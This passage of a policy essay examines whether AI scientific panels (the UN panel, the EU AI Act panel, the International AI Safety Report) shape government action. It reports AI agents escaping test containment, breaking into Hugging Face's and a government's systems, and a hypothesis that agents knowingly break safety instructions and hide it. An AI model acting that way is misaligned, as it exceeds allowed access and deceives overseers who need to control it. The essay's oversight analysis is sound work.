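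The panel's next publication, released on 21 September, was a brief on a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gives two explanations. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards had fallen behind. The more serious possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it.

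A leader who accepts the default interpretation would tell companies to build better test environments, while one who accepts the more serious interpretation would have to ask whether companies should be training such agents at all. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat its uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. Its wording was careful but left leaders to choose between these two policies.

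Two days later Bengio briefed the Security Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) identified him as the panel's co-chair. He asked for a shared system for reporting incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also said that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The panel's annual report is not allowed to prescribe policy, so the recommendations were his own, but a foreign minister in the room could easily have taken them for the panel's.

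Bengio also has a professional stake in one of them. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the laboratory could benefit from international support for that work. His affiliation is public, and he gains far less than an executive would from the opposite advice. By Roger Pielke's standard he is an open advocate, which is respectable. But the panel's findings would be easier to distinguish from Bengio's opinions if someone else had presented them.

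### The EU panel's power to send an alert

The panel under the EU AI Act is the only one of the three that can require an official to respond to it. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost a year after asking for applications. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists general-purpose models as their subject. The panel's rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), bar anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence, so executives like those on Donald Trump's science council could not serve.

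The rule about contracts leaves room for judgement. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI before release. Few people outside the companies know as much as he does about how AI agents deceive their testers, so a stricter rule could have excluded some of the most useful experts. The European Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests with the list of names, so outsiders can judge any conflicts for themselves.

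Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can then demand documents, have the model evaluated and require the company to act.

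The procedure has four steps:

1. A majority of the members, 31 if all 60 places are filled, votes for the alert.
2. The panel sends it with reasons and evidence through a secure channel.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process it, though the clock does not start until the Office considers the alert complete.
4. The Office opens one of the measures in the Act or closes the alert.

The members may struggle to get evidence for the first step. To request a company's private documents, they need the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse the request. Only the rapporteur and contributors assigned to the task, normally three people, may see what the company sends. In a bare majority of 31, at least 28 members would be voting on documents they had not read. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it also means that most members must rely on a few colleagues' conclusions,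 a form of uncertainty absorption, when the panel uses its strongest power.

The panel does not appear to have sent an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the 23 November meeting, mentions none. The panel could still have sent one that was not made public, because the rules allow the Commission to withhold confidential information and do not clearly require it to announce an alert.

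The members have had less need of one, since the AI Office was already investigating. After a special meeting on 9 October about agents that had escaped from tests, they contributed questions to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

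This is modest work, but it is the clearest case of one of the three panels changing what a public authority did. The harder test will come if the members think a model is dangerous but the AI Office would rather not act. The Commission appoints the members, chooses who works on each task and can dismiss them for breaking the rules. But they can start an alert on their own initiative, and the Office would then have to decide whether to act.

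### Can a panel keep up with the models?

Bengio's team finished writing the 2025 International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, o3 scored about 76% within the test's cost limit. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, had scored 5%. The report's account of what models could do was therefore out of date when it was published on 29 January 2025.

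Bengio addressed o3's result in a note at the front of the report. He wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a result out of reach. He warned readers to bear the advance in mind when reading the report's risk assessments, and added that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world. The note was prompt and candid, but Bengio left readers to work out which assessments to change.

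The first of two short "key updates", published on 15 October 2025, gave a fuller answer. It explained that recent gains had come largely from training models to reason in steps and letting them compute for longer before answering, rather than simply from making them bigger. Officials needed to know this because both Joe Biden's order and the EU Act had set their thresholds by training compute, but the update came almost ten months after o3. The second update, on safeguards, followed in November.

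The same thing happened to the next edition, published in February 2026. It concluded that models could not yet reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks by themselves. Nine weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos, which soon completed the British institute's simulated network attack in some of its attempts.

Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 8 over the 12 months between annual reports, but by about 22% to 41% over the roughly two months between the Hugging Face attack and the panel's brief. Short papers on single events are therefore a better format than annual reports for news about capabilities. The panel published its brief as an "advance unedited version"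 so that it would be out in time for the leaders' meetings.

The climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports, which is fast enough for its subject. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the panel gave the same likely range in 2013, so a head of government who read an old summary would not have been badly misled. A summary of what AI models can do would be badly misleading after two years.

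Line-by-line approval would make the AI panels even slower and would let the American or Chinese government veto any sentence. The panels have chosen speed and independence, which seems right for evidence that goes out of date within months, but without approval they cannot expect governments to commit politically to the findings.

### Did a panel change any leader's mind?

There is very little evidence that a report by any of these panels changed a head of government's position on AI. No head of government appears to have said so publicly.

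The 2025 report was supposed to inform the Paris summit, which opened 12 days after it came out. JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety, and President Emmanuel Macron used the event to announce investments. Both had settled on those positions before the report appeared.

The best candidate for influence is a statement that 22 leaders and foreign ministers issued on 21 September 2026, at the initiative of Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asks UN members to consider a new international institution. The signatories included Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

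The leaders cited "leading scientists and executives" warning about the pace of development, and did not name a panel. The UN brief came out the same day, too late to have prompted a statement that so many governments had to clear in advance. The July report could have prompted it, but the leaders put the summer's escapes first, and these are the more likely cause. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and a signatory, disclosed two days after the statement that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. That incident was enough to show him, without a scientific panel, that such things could happen.

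The origins of the proposals that followed are just as hard to trace. At the Security Council, Bengio and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for incident reporting, and American and Chinese negotiators had begun their own talks on AI the day before the brief appeared. The panel may have made the idea easier to defend, since a minister could cite 40 experts from every region instead of a company.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that US President Donald Trump dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

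The climate panel has not often changed leaders' minds directly either. In 2001 President George W. Bush's White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the panel's conclusions. The academy broadly agreed with them, but Bush continued to oppose the Kyoto climate treaty.

The IPCC had more influence in Britain, where a domestic body helped. A week after the panel published its 1.5°C report in October 2018, British ministers asked their statutory Climate Change Committee whether the country's target should change. The committee recommended replacing the target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero by the same year, and Prime Minister Theresa May put the new target into law in June 2019. Street protests and May's wish for a legacy probably helped too, but the committee had turned a global assessment into a specific national target, and ministers were legally required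 to respond to its advice. The AI Security Institute can write to the prime minister just as directly, but he has no legal duty to reply.
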